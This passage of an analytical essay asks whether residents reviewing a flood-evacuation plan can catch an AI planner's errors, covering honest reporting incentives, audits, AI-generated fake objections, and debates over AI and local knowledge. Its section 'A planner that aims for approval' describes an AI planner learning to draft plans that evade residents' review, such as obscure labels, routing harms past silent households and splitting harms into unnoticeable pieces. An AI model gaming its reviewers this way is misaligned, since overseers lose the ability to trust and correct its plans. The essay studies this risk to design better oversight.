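so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of two bags, the warden can honestly distinguish five ranges, which are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 bags wide. With a bias of 25 or more, nothing the warden says is any use. Small requests are also more informative than large ones. In the five-range case, the smallest request tells the council the need to within four bags, while the largest could mean anything from 64 to 100.

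Honesty is easier when the possible answers are far apart, because the adviser can't exaggerate just a little. Suppose streets could need only 0, 25, 50 or 75 bags. A warden who wanted 10 more than the street needed would tell the truth, because that would leave the warden 10 bags short of the number wanted, while claiming the next step up would bring 15 too many. Whether the mill gate is locked at night is a similar question, because it has only two possible answers.

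People with a stake in a plan can also be honest about questions that don't affect their stake. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good is sold, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a farmer seeking as much compensation as he can get may tell the truth about which of his fields floods first, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the answer.

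In theory, the council could also ask two people with different interests and warn them that, if their answers differ, it will make a decision they would both hate. Wolitzky admits such a decision may not exist, and a council could hardly punish two households because one of them lied.

Evidence that is hard to fake can help a council judge objections. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts claims that people can invent freely with information that they can withhold but not fake, and places real situations between the two. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, concludes that when people can prove their need is at least as great as they say, everyone ends up revealing their need. Suppose the household with the highest flood mark sends the council a photograph. The council then assumes that anyone who sends nothing had less water, so the household with the next highest mark sends a photograph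 too, and so on. This reasoning fails if the council can't tell whether a silent household is hiding something or never opened the council's letter.

Checking also does little to reveal what a report leaves out. The mill's owner might truthfully report that the footbridge is slippery without mentioning that he could lend the wardens a key. But his wish to keep people off his land doesn't make the report false, just as Brower's interest in a larger whaling quota didn't make him wrong about the whales.

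### Paying for honest answers

When the council can't check an answer, it can compare that answer with the neighbours' and pay people based on the comparison. But paying people just for agreeing would encourage some to lie. Suppose water comes up through the drains in 10% of cellars, and when one person's cellar is wet, a given neighbour's has a 40% chance of being wet too. The owner of a wet cellar expects the neighbour to say "no" 60% of the time, so she earns more by saying "no" herself.

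The council can correct this by paying more for agreement on a rare answer. Suppose it pays £10 if two neighbours both say "yes" and £1.11 if both say "no". Each payment is £1 divided by the share of cellars that the answer describes. The owner of a wet cellar expects £4 from saying "yes" and 67p from saying "no". The owner of a dry cellar has only a 6.7% chance that the neighbour's is wet, so they expect 67p from "yes" and £1.04 from "no". Both owners expect more from telling the truth, provided the neighbour tells the truth too.

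In this version, the council has to know beforehand how common wet cellars are. Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) avoids this by also asking people to predict what others will say. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The payments that made neighbours in Amravati more accurate used a related method.

People who know the formula might exploit it. If a whole street agreed to say "yes", everybody would collect £10, while honest answers earn £1.33 on average. A £10 payment is also too small to sway somebody who thinks the wall will take thousands off the value of her house. The scheme also fails for facts that only one household knows. If only a grandmother's family knows that she cannot climb steps, no neighbour will give a matching answer, and the family earns nothing by reporting it. These payments work best for facts that many people know, which the council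 would probably have heard about anyway.

### Facts that people have a reason to hide

Sometimes the person who could correct an official's mistake would lose money by doing so. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the programme's cost if its payment errors reach 6% of benefits. States can reduce errors by rechecking cases before they pay. In the simulation, either an AI system reads every file and flags discrepancies for staff to review, or staff search the cases that a statistical model rates as risky, or both.

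The data come from audits in which officials re-interviewed recipients and recorded the cause of each error. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI could flag a wage that a caseworker miscopied from a payslip. It could not flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to it.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, AI flags alone bring 19 below that threshold. Under these assumptions, the other eight miss the target because of facts that are not in the files, so reading the files better would not help. Massachusetts, for example, is still above 6% after the AI has flagged every error it can detect. All 27 fall below 6% if the AI can also detect what applicants and other informants left out or got wrong.

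Nobody has yet tested whether AI detects these errors as well as Chohlas-Wood assumes. With a narrower list of detectable errors, AI flags alone succeed in only 14 jurisdictions. Searching the risky cases succeeds in 25, and combining the methods succeeds in 26, usually at a much lower cost. But part of the staff's success is built into the simulation, which assumes that half the time, a ten-minute check of an applicant's earnings corrects every error in them, including undeclared income. Somebody reading the same file seems unlikely to find a job that the file doesn't mention.

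The applicant knows more about her income than anyone else. If she reviewed the decision, she would probably point out an underpayment but not an overpayment. Some omissions are honest mistakes, which she would not notice.

In the flood district, a landlord who illegally rents out a basement knows that somebody sleeps below the waterline but may leave this off the form. The council would learn about more of these basements if it promised not to show the forms to housing inspectors, and about still more if it also asked the tenants.

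### Knowing about a problem and speaking up

People with nothing to hide may still leave it to others to object. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to measure the materials, and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24% of the money officials said they had spent was missing.

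Olken told some villages, chosen by lottery, that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. This reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. He also tried to increase participation through a separate, independent lottery, which picked 401 of the 608 villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations each to the meetings where officials explained what they had spent. Some of those villages also received anonymous comment forms, which villagers returned in sealed boxes.

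The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but they and the forms reduced the total share missing by only two or three percentage points, which could be chance. Invitations cut the missing share of wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost.

What villagers stood to gain seems to explain this difference better than what they could see. Olken's evidence suggests that missing gravel was not harder for them to detect than missing wages, since their suspicions of corruption matched inflated prices for materials fairly well and missing wages hardly at all. Officials often stole wages by asking people to work unpaid and then charging the project for their labour, so a worker who exposed this might get the money. Anyone who exposed the missing gravel would get only a slightly better road, along with everybody else. This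 evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason for caution about the argument's fourth premise, because people may know about a fault and say nothing.

Where schools distributed the comment forms, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine points, although some of the estimates could be due to chance. Where neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not fall. The comments returned there were also more favourable, even though more money was missing, so the heads had probably given the forms to their supporters. The flood council should therefore post its pages to every household itself rather than ask the mill's owner to hand them round.

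Audits also had gaps. Almost 20% of the money was still unaccounted for, and officials' relatives became more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors did not check who was hired.

Auditing may also discourage villagers from checking for themselves. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) builds on Olken's experiment and finds that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. If the same happens with plans, telling residents that a highly capable AI has already checked everything could make them less careful. However, the villagers were looking for theft from a project whose design was final, and people might behave differently when they review a plan.

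### People whose objections carry less weight

When affected people do speak, their knowledge helps only if reviewers believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker too little credit. One of her examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and she has found her fiancé's ring among Ripley's things, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

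Prejudice in the official who checks objections does the most harm when few people know about the flaw. Suppose he upholds only 30% of true objections from tenants, instead of 95%. If a flaw affects five tenant households, the chance of catching it falls from 98.5% to 63%. If it affects only one, the chance falls from 57% to 18%. Requiring the official to visit the place and write down what he found would help, because he would then judge the objection by what he saw there rather than by who made it.

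Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't understand their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for what had happened and gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The term "sexual harassment" came out of the campaign that followed. A council's form could cause a similar problem on a small scale if it has boxes for drains and steps but nowhere for a resident to say she is afraid of sharing a shelter with her former husband.

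The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), argues that excluding people is unfair and also makes a group worse at solving its problems. She draws on research by the economist Bina Agarwal into villages in India and Nepal that managed their local forests. Women gathered most of the firewood and fodder, so they knew the forest well, but men ran most of the committees. Many committees closed the forest without arranging another source of fuel, and women had to walk much further for it or break the rules. A committee that had listened to the women could have foreseen these problems.

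Agarwal later compared many such groups and found that forests recovered better where more women sat on the committee. She thought this was mainly because women helped guard the forest and more people followed the rules. The women's knowledge of plants was probably another reason. As with Khwaja's projects in Baltistan, some of the benefit of including people apparently comes from their cooperation rather than from corrections to the plan.

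### Objections written by AI

A false alarm rate of 2% is plausible only if objecting takes some effort, and AI has made writing an objection almost effortless. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) describes paid tools that read British planning documents, look for breaches of policy and write the objection. Some AI-written objections have reportedly cited legal cases that don't exist. According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, one resident sent more than 500 emails, apparently all written by AI, about one housing scheme in the Midlands. The emails included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, reports that such letters now drown out genuine objections.

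If 500 emails each made a different false claim, an official who wrongly accepted 5% of the claims would accept 25. Checking them all would take that official about three months, at an hour each.

The largest disputed case comes from Southern California, where the regional air quality board voted in June 2025 on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, and it rejected the rules 7 to 5. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that a consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their letters. Five replies are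 too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake.

It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the comments. A Los Angeles Times report republished by Government Technology says an AI-powered platform generated them, while Planning Magazine says only that one may have helped. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign.

People can fake comments without AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a change to American retirement savings, some in the names of dead people. The comments apparently came from five templates with no variation in the text, which made them easy to recognise. AI can word every comment differently, removing that clue.

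Counting comments is an especially poor way to judge a plan. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's site for proposed regulations could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, and one total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received about 164,000. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and gives more weight to the arguments, though elected councillors may find a large number harder to ignore.

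Checking the facts helped Westminster City Council deal with doubtful complaints in its 2024 review of the licence of Heaven, a well-known gay nightclub in London. The council received many emails from supposed neighbours complaining about the club, along with a petition of more than 2,000 names, including 144 Ryans and 128 Zoes. Philip Kolvin, the club's barrister, writes that the emails were AI-written variants of one another. According to 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub*, the council's licensing panel heard evidence about whether the neighbours existed and whether their complaints were true, and then discounted the complaints. A businessman from the area admitted in court in April 2026 that he had made up two of the emails.

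However, the burden of checking fell unfairly on the owner. Kolvin says the council declined to investigate, so the owner had to gather the evidence while also defending his licence. Townsend (2026), in *Westminster resident pleads guilty to falsifying statements in attempt to shutter Heaven*, reports that the culprit received a conditional discharge and had to pay the club £26.

The flood council can protect itself more easily because it knows all 200 addresses. It can print a code on each page, ask anyone else who objects for a name and telephone number, and require every objection to state a fact. It doesn't need to ban AI. Kolvin notes that people who struggle with the language may use it innocently, and a letter written by a chatbot can still be right that the gate is locked.

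### Harms too thinly spread to notice

Somebody could notice each of the flaws described so far. Suppose instead that the flood wall sends slightly more water downstream and raises the yearly risk of death for each of 10,000 people there by 1 in 100,000. On average, one more person would die every ten years. None of the 10,000 could detect the change from experience, and nobody could say afterwards which death the wall had caused. Even if they all reviewed the plan honestly and carefully, they would probably approve it.

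The Californian heater rules show how this can distort a review even without fake letters. The air quality agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs over roughly three decades. The agency serves more than 17 million people, so the rules would save about one resident in 6,800, and no resident could have written in knowing that her own life would be saved. But a household that wanted a new gas heater could easily see that it might pay an extra fee of $50 to $500.

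Distributed review therefore favours people with a large, visible stake over people who each have a small one, even when the small stakes add up to more. For a similar reason, the villagers in Olken's study protected their wages but not the gravel. Somebody has to add up the small effects, and a central planner with good data can do this better than any resident. If the council does not trust the planner to report the totals honestly, it needs a second analyst to calculate them, because more letters from households won't reveal them.

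### A planner that aims for approval

A planner may learn to produce plans that draw no objections but still contain mistakes. Suppose an AI system produces 100 drafts, of which ten are sound, 80 have a flaw that affects five households, and ten have a flaw that no resident could notice, such as an old factory's solvents in the path of the water. At the rates used earlier, about 17 drafts pass review. Roughly eight are sound, eight have the unnoticeable flaw, and one has a flaw that the five households either missed or objected to without success. Review has raised the share of sound plans from 10% to almost half, but showing these 17 drafts to the same residents again would do little to separate the sound ones from those with the unnoticeable flaw.

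The problem gets worse if developers train the planner to win approval. It might learn to describe the footbridge as "node 41", route the longest walks past households that never return their pages, or divide a large harm into pieces too small for anyone to mention. It could do this without intending to, because training would favour whatever drew fewer objections. The council could instead judge the planner by how evacuations turn out, but it might wait decades for a flood.

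Local knowledge gives some protection here if the planner cannot predict who knows what. Suppose the planner can save money by leaving one of fifty drains unrepaired. If it knows which drains residents watch, it can pick one that nobody watches. If residents watch forty of the fifty and the planner can't tell which, there is an 80% chance that somebody watches the drain it picks. If that person has a 60% chance of noticing the omission in the plan, the planner gets caught 48% of the time. But if residents watch only two of the fifty, the planner gets caught only about 2% of the time, even if it doesn't know which two.

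Each objection also gives the planner a little more information about what residents know, so the protection weakens over repeated rounds. The council could slow this by keeping some households out of the early rounds and showing them only the final draft.

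## Whether an AI planner can gather local knowledge itself

After enough rounds of objections, the planner would know about the gate, the drains and the grandmother who cannot climb steps, and nobody would need to report them again. A capable planner might learn such facts sooner by collecting them itself before drafting a plan. Economists disagree about how much of this knowledge AI could collect. Most of them are debating who should run a business or an economy, so only some of their arguments apply to people who check a plan.

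### The case for central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will erode the advantage of Hayek's man on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each café has a physical asset, such as the shop and its ovens, and an information asset, which is what its manager knows about the neighbourhood. The shop earns nothing without that knowledge. All three parties can put effort into the business, for example by learning what local customers like, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to work out who should own the shops so that all three have good reason to make this effort.

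Ownership matters because it determines how well each party would do without the others. The three divide the profits by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters works alone. This happens in half of the possible orders. In a sixth of them, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining third the manager arrives last.

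The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain λ (at least 1) is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both shops together. Local autonomy α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that effort's value that remains if the manager runs one shop alone instead of with headquarters. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 when a manager and headquarters run one shop. The table shows what a manager gains from that unit. It omits the case where all three work together, because the gain is then the same whoever owns the shops.

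| | Headquarters owns the shops | Managers own the shops |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' knowledge cannot move | 1/6 | 1/6 + α/2 |
| Managers' knowledge can move | λ/6 | 1/6 + α/2 |

The top row is Hayek's case, where only a shop's manager knows how to run it. If one manager is missing, headquarters can't run that shop even if it owns both, so the coordination gain disappears. Headquarters has the same incentive to make an effort whoever owns the shops, but managers have a stronger one if they own them. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ would have been.

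In the bottom row, AI has turned the managers' knowledge into something headquarters can hold. A manager now has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the shops, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. It can also be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' effort is especially valuable. If managers keep half the value of their effort when working alone, coordination has to multiply that value by more than 2.5.

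A headquarters that holds all the knowledge may still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N identical managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their shops at a time. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers, α = 0.5 and a headquarters that can handle five shops, central ownership does better than local ownership only if λ exceeds about 3.2. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten shops, the threshold falls to about 1.6. A chain in which coordination doubles the value of effort (λ = 2) would therefore do better with local owners before the improvement and a central owner after it. The effect is larger in bigger organisations. With 200 managers and the same α, the threshold falls from about 15 when headquarters can handle 20 shops to about 1.5 when it can handle them all.

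### What the model means for reviewers

This model does not include anyone who reviews a plan. Its managers gain from their knowledge because they own something, whereas a resident who reports the gate owns no share of the flood plan. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that AI can make local knowledge transferable, and it treats the transfer as complete and free. But a planner collects knowledge piece by piece, and it has to get many of the pieces by asking the people who would otherwise have reviewed its plan.

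The evidence that an AI planner can gather local knowledge itself comes largely from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff came to decide what each shop stocked. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

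Decisions clearly did move to the centre, but big chains also buy more cheaply, and a chain can drive out a local shop without learning anything the shopkeeper knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also mention a 2025 trial in which Anthropic let an AI system make every key decision for a small online shop. The shop failed to make a profit, though models have improved a great deal since.

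Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for several exceptions. People may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices, in handling rare situations with little data, and in knowing their own unusual preferences. Decisions may also have to stay local where messages take too long, as with a rover on Mars, or where the law or public opinion requires a human to decide. They expect the human advantage in rare cases to shrink as AI systems encounter more of them and learn from fewer examples. The mill gate is also a rare case. Experience of a thousand other districts could teach a planner to ask about gates, but the planner would still have to find out when this one is locked. In the published chapter's abstract, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write a little more cautiously that AI "can shift" control, where the draft had "shifts".

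AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local people. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply, while manuals already spell out many of the local decisions. An independent café owner with a capable AI could forecast demand as well as the chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but think the centre would still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot.

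Goldfarb's argument may be more important for reviewers. A resident could ask her own AI assistant what page 87 of the flood plan means for her street and whether the plan's walking times add up. She would then have much of the planner's skill as well as her knowledge of the gate, and would be more likely to notice where the plan conflicts with what she knows.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect in advance

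Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, grants that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning by improving data collection, prediction and logistics. Zou denies that this solves Hayek's knowledge problem, because people often create economic knowledge only by acting for themselves. A planner can simulate prices, but nobody has risked money by trading at them. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar case, drawing on the economist Lynne Kiesling. On this view, some knowledge exists only while people are acting for a purpose in a particular setting. No procedure that works beforehand and outside a market can reproduce that knowledge, and Davidson counts AI as such a procedure.

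Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so a better survey could not have found that demand before the launch.

This is a strong argument about new products, but it gives local reviewers no advantage over an AI planner. Asking residents to comment on a draft also takes place beforehand and outside a market. If nobody can know which assembly point will fill up until people start walking, the residents don't know either. Sony's surveys resembled a review by affected people, and those people were wrong about what they would want. Zou and Davidson give reasons to let people act for themselves, which goes further than letting them comment.

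Cosmos Institute also argues that however well an AI planner reasons, it inherits people's decisions about what goes into its data. A bank that wants AI to learn how a manager senses trouble in a meeting might record the conversation and whether the customer repaid the loan, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. Similarly, a census may include a question about disability but none about whether the lift works. This argument supports having residents review plans, because they can raise subjects that nobody thought to put on the form.

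One reader replied that Cosmos Institute had set too high a standard. Even if perfect planning is impossible, the reader argued, a state with sensors and language models could plan far more than states do today, and could do serious damage by doing so. The comparison with today's planning is the relevant one for the flood district, since the council will draw up some plan whether or not anyone can plan an economy.

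### A company with a stake in local knowledge

Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sided with Hayek in its July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay describes productive knowledge as tacit, local and short-lived, and held by the people who acquired it through their work. A shopkeeper who rearranges the shelves keeps learning from what customers do next, so a database of what she knew last month is already out of date. It concludes that AI must itself be spread out to benefit from such scattered knowledge, with each organisation shaping its own model.

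The essay explains that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and easy to state and no facts are hidden. In a flood plan, calculating how water spreads over a known surface is close to chess, unlike determining who can get out of which house and what they would give up to stay.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports that the company earns its revenue from Tinker, a tool for customising AI models, and the essay says that the company benefits when customers use what sets them apart. The other side also has an interest to declare, since the slides Hitzig and Brynjolfsson used to present their model in September 2025 listed OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.

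The product is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes people training models with their own knowledge. If a shopkeeper can train her expertise into a model, whoever gets a copy of that model has some of her expertise, which is the transfer Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have in mind. The essay's best answer is that the copy becomes outdated. That matters less for the mill owner's habit of locking the gate at dusk, which may go back twenty years, than for the number of cars in the district, which changes by the hour.

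Some non-commercial theoretical work also supports keeping AI systems local. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from what people believe and feed the results back to them. Systems trained on nearby or specialised data improved learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

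### Sensors and records

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any AI planner could collect enough data to predict accurately, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). It is hard to judge whether he is right about data in general, because different collection methods capture different kinds of local knowledge.

AI is already good at reading, so an AI planner could go through fifty years of parish minutes in an afternoon and find, for example, that there is an old rubbish tip under a pumping station. Residents will probably lose their advantage in recorded facts first, except where records have not been scanned or their owners will not release them.

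Sensors are well suited to collecting the kind of facts Hayek emphasized. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig revisit his examples and argue that central data systems can now detect a half-empty lorry, surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. In the flood district, cameras at the railway station could count the residents' cars every hour, and a sensor could report whether the gate was open on the night of a flood. This information would be more current than any comment from last spring.

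An AI planner could gather some local knowledge through sensors, but somebody has to think of putting one on a particular gate. Phone records might show that people stop crossing a bridge at dusk, though in Bangladesh such records ranked households by poverty far less accurately than information collected door to door. New sensors also have no record of what happened before they were installed. If each year brings an independent 10% chance of a serious flood, a network installed five years ago has a 41% chance of having recorded one (1 − 0.9⁵), while someone who has lived there for thirty years has a 96% chance of having seen one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Old photographs and newspapers would give the planner some of that history, but probably not which cellar filled first.

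### Interviews by AI

An AI planner could ask people for unrecorded facts that are easy to state. AI interviewers can talk to all 200 households on the same evening, in whatever language each prefers.

The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested AI interviewers in a 2025 hiring experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were hired and still in the job after a month. Transcripts of the AI interviews also contained more information relevant to hiring. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. This is good evidence that AI can gather facts from many people when it is clear beforehand what information is needed and people want to share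 it.

The flood planner often cannot identify which facts it needs. With AI interviewers, people would not have to spend time listening to every household. But if each household could state 500 facts, as supposed earlier, it would still have to talk for 83 minutes and might never mention the gate.

The interviewer could improve on this by working from a draft plan. Asking "We plan to send you over the footbridge at night. Could you get onto it?" would prompt the resident to mention the gate within seconds. She would then be reviewing the plan, because she would be checking one of its assumptions. An AI interviewer makes review cheaper and more thorough, and can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, but it still needs the resident's knowledge.

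People may also keep things from an AI that they would keep from an official. A landlord with an illegal basement tenant has reason to lie to both, and perhaps more reason to lie to the AI if it can compare his answer with every other record it holds. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible. How much an AI planner can learn therefore depends partly on whether people expect it to use what they tell it against them.

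### Agents inside workplaces

Interviews are of little use for skills that people cannot describe, but an AI system could watch them at work instead. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so the workers did not have to explain their methods. They resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced gained little, as one would expect if the assistant was passing on what the best workers already did.

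Self-driving cars are a more dramatic example, because Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager interprets people. But customer support also involves interpreting people, so this distinction cannot be the whole explanation. The number of recorded examples may matter more. A support centre records thousands of conversations and whether each one solved the problem. The boatman may have landed in high water a dozen times in thirty years, with nobody filming. An AI system that rode in his boat every day would learn very little about the high-water landings in the plan, because almost all the landings it saw would be ordinary ones.

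Agents also have trouble with documented private systems. C3 AI, a software company, tested models on coding tasks in its own system, which does not appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models which could only look up relevant documents passed 11% of the tests. Leading models working as agents with tools passed about 60%, but took around two minutes to respond. C3 AI published the figures to explain why it trains its own models, so it had a reason to stress the shortfall. Still, the results show how much an AI system can gain from exploring a workplace rather than just reading its files. The agents still failed about 40% of the tests, so access to the facts does not guarantee good use of them.

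An AI planner could put agents in the mill, the school and the bus depot, where they would learn many facts without anyone reporting them. An agent running the mill's locks would learn about the gate on its first evening. But most of what matters in an evacuation happens in people's homes, and few residents would want the council's agent there.

### Simulated residents

An AI planner could simulate the residents and show the plan to the simulations instead of asking the residents themselves. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The simulations gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. When people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers rated the simulations 85% as accurate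 as people's own repeated answers.

Later results were less impressive. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared real people with simulations built from a long set of each person's earlier answers, in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less. Correlation shows whether the simulations capture differences between people, which the share of matching answers may not, because a simulation can match many answers just by giving the most common one. A flood planner needs to know about those differences, because most households will leave when the siren sounds but the plan also has to allow for the farmer who won't.

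Better models will probably predict preferences more accurately than these did, but their simulations still cannot include a gate that nobody has told the planner about. Two hundred simulated households would all cross the footbridge safely. Their approval would add nothing to the planner's own, and it would do harm if the council mistook it for 200 independent checks.

Simulated residents can still help a planner prepare a real review. They could reveal that calling the bridge "node 41" confuses people, or that residents of three streets would object to the same clause. The planner could then fix these problems before real residents have to deal with them.

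| Kind of local knowledge | Most promising way to collect it | What the planner would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on record somewhere | AI that reads archives | Records that are only on paper or that owners withhold |
| Unrecorded facts that are easy to state | AI interviews based on a draft plan | Facts that people hide or do not connect with the plan |
| Tacit skill | Watching skilled people at work | Skills that people rarely use |
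| Preferences and intentions | Interviews, with simulations to fill gaps | Unusual households and changes of mind |
| Facts that do not exist until people act | Live sensors on the night | Anything it needed to know beforehand |

### A simulated planner that starts with the local facts

An experiment could test this by having a central planner compete with a market in an artificial economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) examines a program that does this. Each artificial economy has 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand, calculates what every industry must produce to supply consumers and the other industries, and gives priority to essential goods. In two versions of the market, firms respond to prices. A scoring rule then combines eleven kinds of failure, such as shortages, inequality and corruption,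 into a single loss.

The planner's average loss was 0.102 in the first ten worlds and 0.110 in five more, compared with 0.268 and 0.270 for the better of the two markets. It also beat both markets in all of another hundred worlds. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8% of essential demand unmet, while the better market left 67%.

Fernández Salguero warns that these results do not show that planning works better in reality. The planner receives a noisy estimate of true demand and a correction based on each region's hidden local information, and its estimates end up wrong by only about 3%. The program therefore gives the planner "the very knowledge that the Hayekian critique treats as difficult to centralize", while individual firms get no such help. The planner also knows how much of each input every industry needs and each industry's capacity.

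The market has other handicaps. The program assigns firms to industries at random and lets no new ones enter, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 industries have no firm. It also fixes the planner's score for violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does. Despite the word "polycentric" in the title, the planner is a single algorithm, so the program never tests a system in which regions plan for themselves and a centre coordinates them.

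The simulation does support the narrower point that calculation is no longer the main difficulty. The program solved the core equations for 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second. A fair test of whether a planner can gather local knowledge would give each firm and household its own facts, make the planner rely on reports that people might get wrong or falsify, and charge it for collecting those reports. The flood council could not learn from the current program whether its planner could find out about the gate.

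### Whether AI advice stops people learning

Residents could also lose their advantage because they stop learning about their own surroundings. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how this might begin. Everyone in their model needs general knowledge, such as how floods behave, and knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how water reaches their cellar. Effort spent learning about the cellar also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. In simplified notation, how precisely a person knows their own circumstances is

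Y = b + k·e + τ,

where b is what they would know without trying, e is their effort, k is how much a unit of effort teaches them, and τ is the precision of AI advice about their situation. As τ rises, effort brings less extra benefit, so people make less of it.

Each person can still come out ahead at first. The damage is to general knowledge, which wears out as the world changes and which only people's effort renews. If X is its precision today, E is what everybody's effort adds and s is how much the world changes, then tomorrow's precision X′ satisfies

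1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + s.

Suppose s is 0.1 and E is 2.67. General knowledge then stays at 4. If AI advice halves E, general knowledge drops to about 3.5 in the next period and would settle at about 3. But people have less reason to learn about their own cellars when general knowledge is lower, so effort falls again, and in some versions of the model general knowledge eventually disappears. Personal advice is then useless, because the model assumes that people cannot use facts about their own circumstances without general knowledge. AI advice can therefore harm people in the long run if it is very accurate, even though a little accuracy helps them.

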